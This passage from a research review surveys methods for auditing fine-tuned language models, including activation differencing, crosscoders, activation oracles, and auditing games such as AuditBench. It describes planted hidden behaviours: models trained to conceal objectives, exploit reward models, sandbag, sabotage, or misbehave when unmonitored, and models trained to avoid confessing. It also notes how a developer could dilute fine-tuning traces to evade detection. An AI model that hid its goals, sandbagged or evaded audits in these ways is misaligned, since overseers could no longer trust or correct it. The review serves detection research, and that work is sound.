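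A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, *B* and *A* have 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers each. Together that is 524,288, or about 3 per cent of the table. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and put adapters on only two kinds of table, which cut the file for a tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The rank also limits what the adapter can do at each table. *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers in an input *x* to 64, and *B* expands those 64 into a change to the output, so the adapter can respond to at most 64 independent directions in the input. This limits the model's behaviour only weakly, because all the later layers process the altered activations. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 to learn a task.

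### Detaching and subtracting

While the adapter is separate, the program computes *Wx* and (α/*r*)*BAx* and adds them. Without the second term, the output is exactly *Wx*, as it was before the fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes how to keep several adapters on one model, switch between them or disable them all. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* suggests a use in DPO, which compares the model in training (adapter on) with the earlier model (adapter off). An investigator can use the same switch to ablate the whole fine-tune while keeping the prompt and the original weights the same.

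An owner can merge the adapter to make the model run faster, by computing *W*′ once and storing only the result. Nobody can recover *W* from *W*′ alone, because infinitely many pairs of tables have the same sum, but anyone who also has the adapter can subtract (α/*r*)*BA* from *W*′ to get *W* back. If the original is available, subtracting it from *W*′ gives the change, and a change of very low rank probably came from an adapter. Either subtraction can leave small rounding errors because computers store weights with limited precision, so keeping a copy of the original is safer than reconstructing it.

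Owners can lose this option by accident. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes one merging command that does not keep the adapter in memory and another that keeps it so the owner can reverse the merge. The guide also describes a variant, OLoRA, that alters the original weights before training begins. Removing an OLoRA adapter alone would therefore not restore the model the developer started with.

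### Reading the difference on unrelated text

Two of the researchers who corrected the crosscoder's errors have also developed a simpler way to find out what a fine-tune taught. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues run the original and tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They record activations from the middle layer at the first five tokens of each sample, and compute

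δ = *h*(tuned) − *h*(original).

They then average δ over all the samples, separately for each of the five positions. These averages carry information about the training data, even though the text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning.

Researchers have read the average difference in two ways. The first is to decode it into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words in a simple pattern, and records which tokens the model then predicts. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second is to steer the tuned model by adding the difference at every token while it answers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered Qwen model wrote about high-growth stocks.

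They tested 33 tuned models, built on seven originals with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights:

- 20 had learned false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents;
- 6 had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice;
- 6 played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word;
- 1 had acquired a love of cats from number sequences, by subliminal learning.

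To test whether the readings were informative to someone who did not know the answer, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had learned, and could send a limited number of prompts to the original and tuned models. Comparison agents received the models' ordinary answers to the 20 questions the researchers had used for steering, instead of the readings. Another model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

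| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, no further prompts | 82% of models | 24% |
| Readings, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No readings, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 was easy to get. For a model trained on bad medical advice, an agent could get it by naming medicine without noticing that the advice was bad. The readings therefore usually revealed the subject of the training, and much less often the details. The 1 per cent figure is odd, since one model in 33 would already be 3 per cent. The paper's claim that readings made agents "over 30 times better" at finding details seems to depend on that figure. The advantage of having readings also varied with the type of model. Agents without them did very well on the word-game models, whose replies openly named the game.

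The method needs activations from both models but not the adapter itself, so it can still be used after the adapter has been merged into the model's weights. It also doesn't need the exact model the developer started from. In a test on ten of the false-fact models, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the tuned chat model with the pretrained model behind it instead of with the chat model before tuning.

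### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always shifting its activations towards cakes, even at the start of a text about something else.

They tested this by undoing the shift. At every token, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

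*h̃* = *P* *h*(original) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(tuned), where *P* = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖².

Here δ̄ is the average difference, *P* picks out the part of the activations along it, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. In all three models tested, this replacement made the tuned model worse at predicting its own training data. In the Qwen and Llama models it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift was a harmful side effect there. In the Gemma model it made predictions on ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing the activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

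Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. The added text also made Llama learn the false fact less well, but it affected Qwen and Gemma much less. A developer who wanted to hide what a fine-tune had taught could therefore probably make this method fail without losing most of the intended effect.

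Because of these results, Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly tuned models are realistic substitutes for ordinary ones. Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant using varied data and several objectives. When the researchers applied their method to that kind of chat tuning, they found little or no trace. Tuning for a somewhat broader domain left a partial trace. A tool that easily finds a planted fact about cake could therefore miss a habit picked up in ordinary training. The same problem could affect AuditBench, a collection of test models whose hidden behaviours researchers installed with adapters.

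### A crosscoder for small changes

A crosscoder describes two models with one list of features, so in principle it should also find what a fine-tune added. But Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble using theirs for this. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a narrow fine-tune changes the activations only slightly, so training uses nearly all of those features for what the two models share.

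In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues add a second term to the training objective, which penalises errors in rebuilding the difference between the models:

‖(*h*ᴮ − *h*ᴬ) − (*D*ᴮ − *D*ᴬ)*z*‖².

Here *A* is the original model, *B* the tuned one, *z* the list of feature strengths, and *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ the tables of directions for the two models. In this term the researchers set all shared features to zero, so only the remaining 80 per cent of the dictionary can account for the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, they have the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the tuned model another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers.

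They tried the method on ten narrowly tuned models, of the same four types that Minder and colleagues used. For each model, they examined the three features with the most unequal directions. They counted a success if at least one of these features was active on relevant text and changed the relevant behaviour when steered. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a version with designated shared features on six, and two ordinary BatchTopK versions on four each, although the paper lists five successes for one of them.

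Adding the features to the original models also changed their behaviour. An original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed once the researchers added the feature from the tuned version. In the misaligned models, they found one feature that increased harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Adding the first to an original model strongly induced misalignment, but subtracting it from a tuned model reduced misalignment less strongly. The feature is therefore closer to sufficient than to necessary, like several that Vetter and colleagues found. For the model that loved cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects except on questions about favourite animals.

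To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, and no feature stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations, so there is no difference to rebuild. Comparing a model with a version tuned on varied, harmless data would be a harder test and closer to what an auditor would face.

The new crosscoder did not clearly beat the simpler method of subtracting activations. A GPT-5.2 grader guessed the training objective from the crosscoder's features and steered answers. Its scores were similar to those Minder and colleagues had reported for the simpler method, except on the cat model, where the simpler method did better. The comparison is rough because only the agents in the earlier study could question the models.

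### When the original model is missing

Subtracting activations and training a crosscoder on both versions require a copy of the model before the fine-tune, or something close to it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel of other models instead. They train one large sparse dictionary, the *atlas*, on four models from different developers. To examine a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text, and fit a table *D* that predicts the new model's activations *h* from the panel's features *z*. What the panel cannot predict is the residual:

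*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on this residual. In the main experiment, they used it to look for planted behaviour in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, with an atlas for each that excluded that model. They trained three adapters for each model. One promoted an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, another argued for Ptolemy's astronomy, and the third worked praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They merged each adapter into its model, leaving no separate file to detach.

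Wu and Che ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on answers that showed the behaviour than on control answers. In every run, a feature for the planted behaviour came first. They then combined the top six directions and subtracted them with increasing strength while the model wrote:

| Strength of suppression | Share of answers with the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
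| 14 | 0.588 |
| 15 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.000 |

These are averages over all six combinations of model and adapter. Suppressing the directions only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64, so the behaviour depended on what the model computed as it generated its response.

The fall to zero is weaker evidence of a targeted fix than it looks, because an answer too generic to mention a dessert brand would also count as a success. Wu and Che acknowledge that such suppression can make answers generic, and treat it as a diagnostic rather than a finished repair. Suppressing random directions at the same strength would help to rule out that explanation. The control answers could not reveal damage to the model's other abilities, because they were free of the planted behaviour from the start and stayed that way.

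The ranking also depended on prompts that already brought out the behaviour in every answer. An auditor who has such prompts knows roughly what is wrong, so the experiment tests whether the method can locate a known behaviour inside the model, not whether it can discover an unknown one.

Two other tools did worse on the Mistral models. The best relevant feature ranked twelfth on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a crosscoder. But the crosscoder compared the altered Mistral with Llama, which differs from it in many ways. An owner would normally compare the altered Mistral with the unaltered one, and Wu and Che did not include that comparison.

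They also examined an unaltered Qwen model. The residual contained features for subjects such as emergency powers and media suspensions during unrest. Suppressing them cut refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent, and answers that stressed law and order on another set from 100 to 42 per cent. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unaffected. Testing these answers is a more useful check for side effects than the one in the adapter experiment. However, all four models on the panel came from Western developers. If the panel had included a model more closely related to Qwen, the atlas might have absorbed these features, in which case they would not have appeared in the residual.

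### Comparing outputs alone

An investigator who can only send prompts may still learn a lot by comparing many answers from two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis such as "model A gives shorter answers", and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

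Each hypothesis has two scores. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often, in those cases, the hypothesis points to the right model. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of 500 prompts). The method also revealed that the tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

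Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder and found that the two performed about equally well. The autoencoder was attached to a separate Llama model that read the finished answers, so neither method used the activations of the models under comparison. The experiment therefore did not test whether looking inside a model adds much, although the paper's title could suggest that it adds little. The result shows that an autoencoder is not clearly better than a language model at summarising differences between texts.

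The study is still a reason to be careful about the large advantage that Minder and colleagues found for agents with readings. Their agents without readings could send at most 50 prompts. If harmful advice appears in 3.4 per cent of ordinary conversations, 50 randomly chosen prompts would elicit it fewer than two times on average. The agents chose their own prompts, which should have helped, but some of the gap may reflect how few answers they saw rather than a limit on what answers can reveal.

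Both methods in the study can miss a trained assumption if the model never states it. Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman, but it never said so in reply to the study's prompts. Both methods found that it wrote shorter and worse answers than the original, but neither found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

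Comparing outputs works even on closed models. The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed one of them, a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

### The share of fine-tuning in a single answer

The comparisons so far describe a fine-tune's general effect on a model, but an owner may want to know how much it contributed to one answer. With an adapter, the output of a single table of weights is the sum of *Wx*, from the original weights, and (α/*r*)*BAx*, from the adapter. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) extends this division to whole layers and to any kind of fine-tuning, as long as the original model is available.

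Let *x*ₗ be the running total of activations that reaches layer *l* of the tuned model. The investigator passes it through the tuned layer and also through the same layer of the original model. The original layer's output is the pretraining part, *P*ₗ, and the tuned layer's output minus *P*ₗ is the fine-tuning part, *F*ₗ. The next total is then

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *P*ₗ + *F*ₗ.

This split is exact for every model, because it only subtracts *P*ₗ and adds it back. The *Tuning Contribution* adds up each part over all the layers, at the last token, and compares their sizes:

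TuCo = ‖Σ*F*ₗ‖ / (‖Σ*P*ₗ‖ + ‖Σ*F*ₗ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values. If the summed pretraining part has size 30 and the summed fine-tuning part has size 10, the score is 0.25.

The pretraining part, *P*ₗ, includes some of the effect of fine-tuning. The investigator computes it from the tuned model's activations, which the fine-tuning parts of earlier layers have already changed, so it differs from what the original model would have computed. A score of a quarter therefore does not mean that fine-tuning caused a quarter of the answer.

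The size of a fine-tuning part also doesn't determine its influence. A small part can turn an answer into a refusal if it points in the right direction, while a large one may not affect the next token at all. Parts can also cancel when summed across layers. If fine-tuning adds 5 in some direction at layer 10 and subtracts 5 at layer 20, the sum is zero, even though the layers in between processed altered activations.

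Nuti and colleagues prove that the final activations of the two models must be close if a related ratio is small at every layer. But their upper bound on the distance contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. With 32 layers and a growth rate of 2 per layer, that factor is above 4 billion, so we can conclude little from the proof about the scores that real models produce.

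One of the paper's experiments shows that the Tuning Contribution, which measures fine-tuning's share of the computation, can rise while fine-tuning makes less difference to the output. Llama 2 7B received prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the final activations of the original and tuned models at first became more alike, yet the Tuning Contribution rose.

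As expected, the score was higher for chat messages than for web text in all nine models tested, and it separated the two well in eight of them. This is a correlation, and the causal evidence comes from a different experiment, which multiplied every *F*ₗ by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Increasing them by a quarter made Llama 2 13B agree 24 per cent more with statements of Christian belief. This shows that the fine-tuning part as a whole affects such answers, but not that the score for any one answer measures that effect.

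Setting the factor to zero restores the original model, just as switching off an adapter does. An owner can therefore check whether an answer depended on fine-tuning by calculating the answer's probability with and without the fine-tuning. If the probability hardly changes, the original model was about as likely to give that answer, whatever the answer's Tuning Contribution.

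## Planted hidden behaviours: how often auditors find them, and with which tools

Unlike Wu and Che, someone who checks a model before release usually doesn't know which behaviour to look for, or whether there is one to find. Researchers imitate this problem with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a secret behaviour into a model and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. The organisers know what the behaviour is, so they can count how often each tool leads to it.

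In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which describes an auditing game played by human teams. The researchers had trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score answers during training in place of human judges, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams did so by inspecting active features from a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. The result is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but with four teams and several techniques, it is a poor measure of what any one tool contributed.

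Auditors did worse in a later game, in which the UK AI Security Institute's red team trained models to *sandbag*, meaning to deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Ten detection methods, some of which used the models' internals or further training, failed to identify these models reliably.

Auditing games with human players are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again, while AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench also uses an agent, but tests it on many more models and gives it a choice of tools.

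### How AuditBench works

AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others have a narrow trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter, in two ways:

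- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Descriptions.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, which report that PRISM-4 behaves this way. During the game, a system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and had another model remove them from the answers. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the other half they used *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of installing them and two ways of suppressing confession gave 56 models. KTO suppressed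 confessions more effectively, and models trained on descriptions still confessed more often than models trained on demonstrations.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating and set system prompts, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another model judges whether any are correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

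This scoring is generous because every model has something to find and wrong guesses aren't penalised. It gives a hit rate but doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

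### Success by tool

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

All the tools in the table except honesty steering are black-box. In text completion, the agent supplies text without chat formatting and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer.

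None of these techniques helped when the agent had to think of the inputs itself. If all 896 runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 34.5 and 35.5 per cent are effectively the same. The gains came when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all. Some of the benefit may come just from the agent seeing many more answers.

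The gains also depended on how the model was trained. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded on 86.6 per cent of runs for description-trained models that were trained not to confess with SFT, and on 82.6 per cent for those trained not to confess with KTO. The overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on demonstration-trained models. The agent probably did better on description-trained models because raw text completion matches the format of their training documents, so the model can produce another report about PRISM-4. Developers do not normally train a model on thousands of reports of its own secret, so the 58 per cent is a poor forecast for a real audit.

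Models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for models trained on descriptions and then with SFT. On these hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

### Where internal tools helped and where they hurt

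Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles, and the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into predicted tokens. On models trained on descriptions with SFT, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. On models trained on demonstrations with SFT, they changed the rate by no more than a point. On KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 points after training on descriptions and 3.8 points after training on demonstrations.

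The sparse autoencoder made little difference overall but was useful in one case. A description-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder's features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, though the researchers picked this case as an illustration from many combinations of tool and behaviour. Other tools also did better on this model. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper in 15 each.

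No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the description-trained SFT version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained SFT version. When the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

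Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, but its score reflects one way of building it. The AuditBench version took the difference in activations between an honest and a dishonest answer and added it at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new contrasting examples to build the honesty direction and applied the steering differently. On description-trained models, its version had a success rate of roughly 83 to 91 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. A low score in AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against a whole type of tool.

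The figure of 35 to 39 per cent does not quite match AuditBench's current results, probably because the researchers have since corrected an error in the training data. On average, 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs had used a user's message as the target answer, so some models invented replies from the user. The researchers retrained the affected models on corrected data and repeated all the experiments.

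### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a copy of the model under study, with an adapter that teaches it this task. It works in three steps:

1. The investigator runs the model under study on a prompt and records its activations *v* at one or more tokens.
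2. She writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded *v*, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The program adds each *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at the matching placeholder, early in the network:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖·*v*/‖*v*‖.

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing its direction. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the program adds a vector of length 10. This lets activations from different layers enter the oracle at a similar strength.

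The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a system prompt not shown to the oracle, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The third task is to predict the words just before or after the recorded stretch. Researchers can make unlimited examples of this task from any text.

The oracle is never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so the auditing tests differ considerably from its training examples. In one test, 20 Gemma models gave hints about a secret word that they had been trained never to state. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret tested.

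An oracle could also do well by inferring the input text from the activations, without reading anything that fine-tuning had added. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and they asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. Open-weight oracles answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. This suggests that the oracles extract some learned information, but not much.

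Oracles are often wrong, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, their wrong answers can look like right ones. AuditBench's version ran the same question five times at each token of 50 prompts, which gave the agent many descriptions to sort through.

### Why useful evidence often did not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their outputs contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations.

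Agents never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On the description-trained behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also mislead the agents. Honesty steering made models produce false confessions of faults, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries raised the number of runs in which agents identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64, but lowered it for concern for animal welfare from 60 to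 37.

Agents may not form the right hypothesis even when they have relevant and accurate evidence. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that passed only the known tests and presented it as a full solution. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents could have followed this up by giving the model an impossible problem, but they asked it generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this change, but agents attributed it to flattery.

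Recognising evidence for a behaviour you already know about is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. Demonstrations in which researchers find a feature that matches a known behaviour therefore tend to overstate how useful the feature would be to an auditor. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might find working out the behaviour less difficult.

### Training a model to report its own behaviour

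An *introspection adapter* avoids part of this problem by producing a hypothesis in words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter that made any of these versions describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the model and ask what is unusual about it.

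With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the best other method in the same comparison. The 53 per cent does not match AuditBench's current figures, so the 59 per cent cannot be ranked against the 58.0 per cent for text completion. The adapter also gave some signal on the UK sandbagging models. With it, 33.0 per cent of their answers contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

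That second rate illustrates the adapter's main weakness, which is that it tends to report behaviours from its training even in models that lack them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven planted behaviours and found that it missed some and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The paper's own adapter detected all seven and made about half as many false reports, but it needs the dataset used for fine-tuning. In AuditBench, the agent can test a false report by questioning the model, and a wrong guess carries no penalty. The same mistake would matter more to an owner deciding whether to release a model.

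### Fine-tuning a few weights as a test

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a hidden behaviour by trying to teach it to the model. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour under some rare trigger will learn to show it everywhere after a smaller change to its weights than a model without it would need.

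The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, *D*. She fine-tunes the model *M* on them for a fixed number of steps, typically 100, but updates only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights. Another model then scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour. Some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so she divides this score by the score after the same number of steps *t* with all the trainable weights:

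*R* = *e*(*M*ₜ,ₚ, *D*) / *e*(*M*ₜ,₁, *D*).

In an invented example, a suspect model scores 40 with 5 per cent of the weights and 80 with all of them, so its *R* is 0.5. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its *R* is 0.1, and the difference is a sign that the suspect already had the behaviour. The choice of *p* matters because with too few weights neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn the behaviour fully.

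Kane and colleagues first made five pairs of Qwen3-8B models. In each pair, one model always behaved well, and the other misbehaved, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers, only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten black-box attacks, including prefilling, could not distinguish the two. With 5 per cent of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its partner did in all five pairs.

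They also trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five sets of examples. Four of the models readily learned their own hidden behaviour but not the others. This control makes it unlikely that the earlier fine-tuning had simply made the models quicker to learn anything bad. The fifth model left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned well.

Seven AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B and trained with KTO, gave similar results. The examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples contained dismissals of internal safety checks and arguments for rapid deployment. The seven models separated most clearly from the original Qwen model when the researchers trained 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's weights. Before the test, the researchers had kept only models that showed their planted behaviour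 clearly enough, so the seven successes did not come from a random sample. The control had received none of AuditBench's training, so a Qwen model with a different planted behaviour would have been a stricter comparison.

Each run of the method tests one candidate behaviour, so the auditor must already suspect a specific one. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not measure its error rates or try it in a realistic audit. It may be most useful when another tool has suggested a behaviour but the auditor cannot find a prompt that confirms it.

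### Naming a behaviour and explaining it

AuditBench's judge checks only whether a guess describes the planted behaviour. For a conditional behaviour, a good description includes the trigger, such as a user who works at Anthropic. The agent can succeed without learning anything about the behaviour's internal mechanism or training origin. When the autoencoder's features led the agent to the bias against regulation, it confirmed the bias by asking more questions. It did not suppress those features to see whether the bias went away, so its success is not evidence that the features produce the bias.

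An auditor can also find many habits and miss the objective that connects them. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a replica of the model from the Marks game. Over 100 questions, the replica reported 16 of 52 habits that exploit reward models' errors, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never reported that it was optimising for reward-model scores, which was its hidden objective. Training away those 16 habits one by one could leave the objective in place.

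Some tools could help explain a behaviour more than others. A researcher can investigate a feature further by steering the model with it, but an activation oracle answers only with a sentence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this answer does not show how the model or the oracle arrived at it.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the AuditBench models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. They installed each behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which Minder and colleagues found can leave clear traces in activation differences. But the AuditBench models were also trained not to confess, which makes auditing harder, while ordinary habits such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins come without such training. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

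Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small OLMo and Gemma models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk in seven different ways and adjusted the training so the resulting models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the preference data for OLMo's normal DPO stage instead of adding a separate fine-tune at the end.

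The quirk was easier to detect in some models than in others, even when the models behaved alike. Activation oracles revealed it 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the more realistic training had produced it. The rate was 16.3 per cent for clean models that the researchers had trained on the answers of quirky models from the other family. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

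Mixing in unrelated data hid most of the trace in the experiments by Minder and colleagues, but it was less reliable here. In eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Adding ordinary text is therefore not a dependable way to make a test model realistic. These models had about a billion weights, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

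A model with a planted behaviour can also be unrealistic because the training damaged it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should stay about as capable as the original. It finds that earlier studies nearly always reported how often the planted behaviour appeared but seldom checked general chat ability. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained models, which kept 95.4 per cent of the original's performance on instruction-following tests but sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

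*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. In the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, the best results generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted. For a behaviour that developed gradually over ordinary training, there may be no such copy to compare with.

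## Unplanned behaviours: do readings of a model's internals help explain them?

Nobody planted most of the odd things that chatbots do, so there is no known cause to check an explanation against. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations by experiment instead. Adam Karvonen, who also led the work on activation oracles, and three Anthropic researchers built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find what triggers it. They then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results of these edits, and found that the tools did not.

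### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE automates the kind of prompt ablation that xAI ran on Grok. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
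3. **Investigate.** An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

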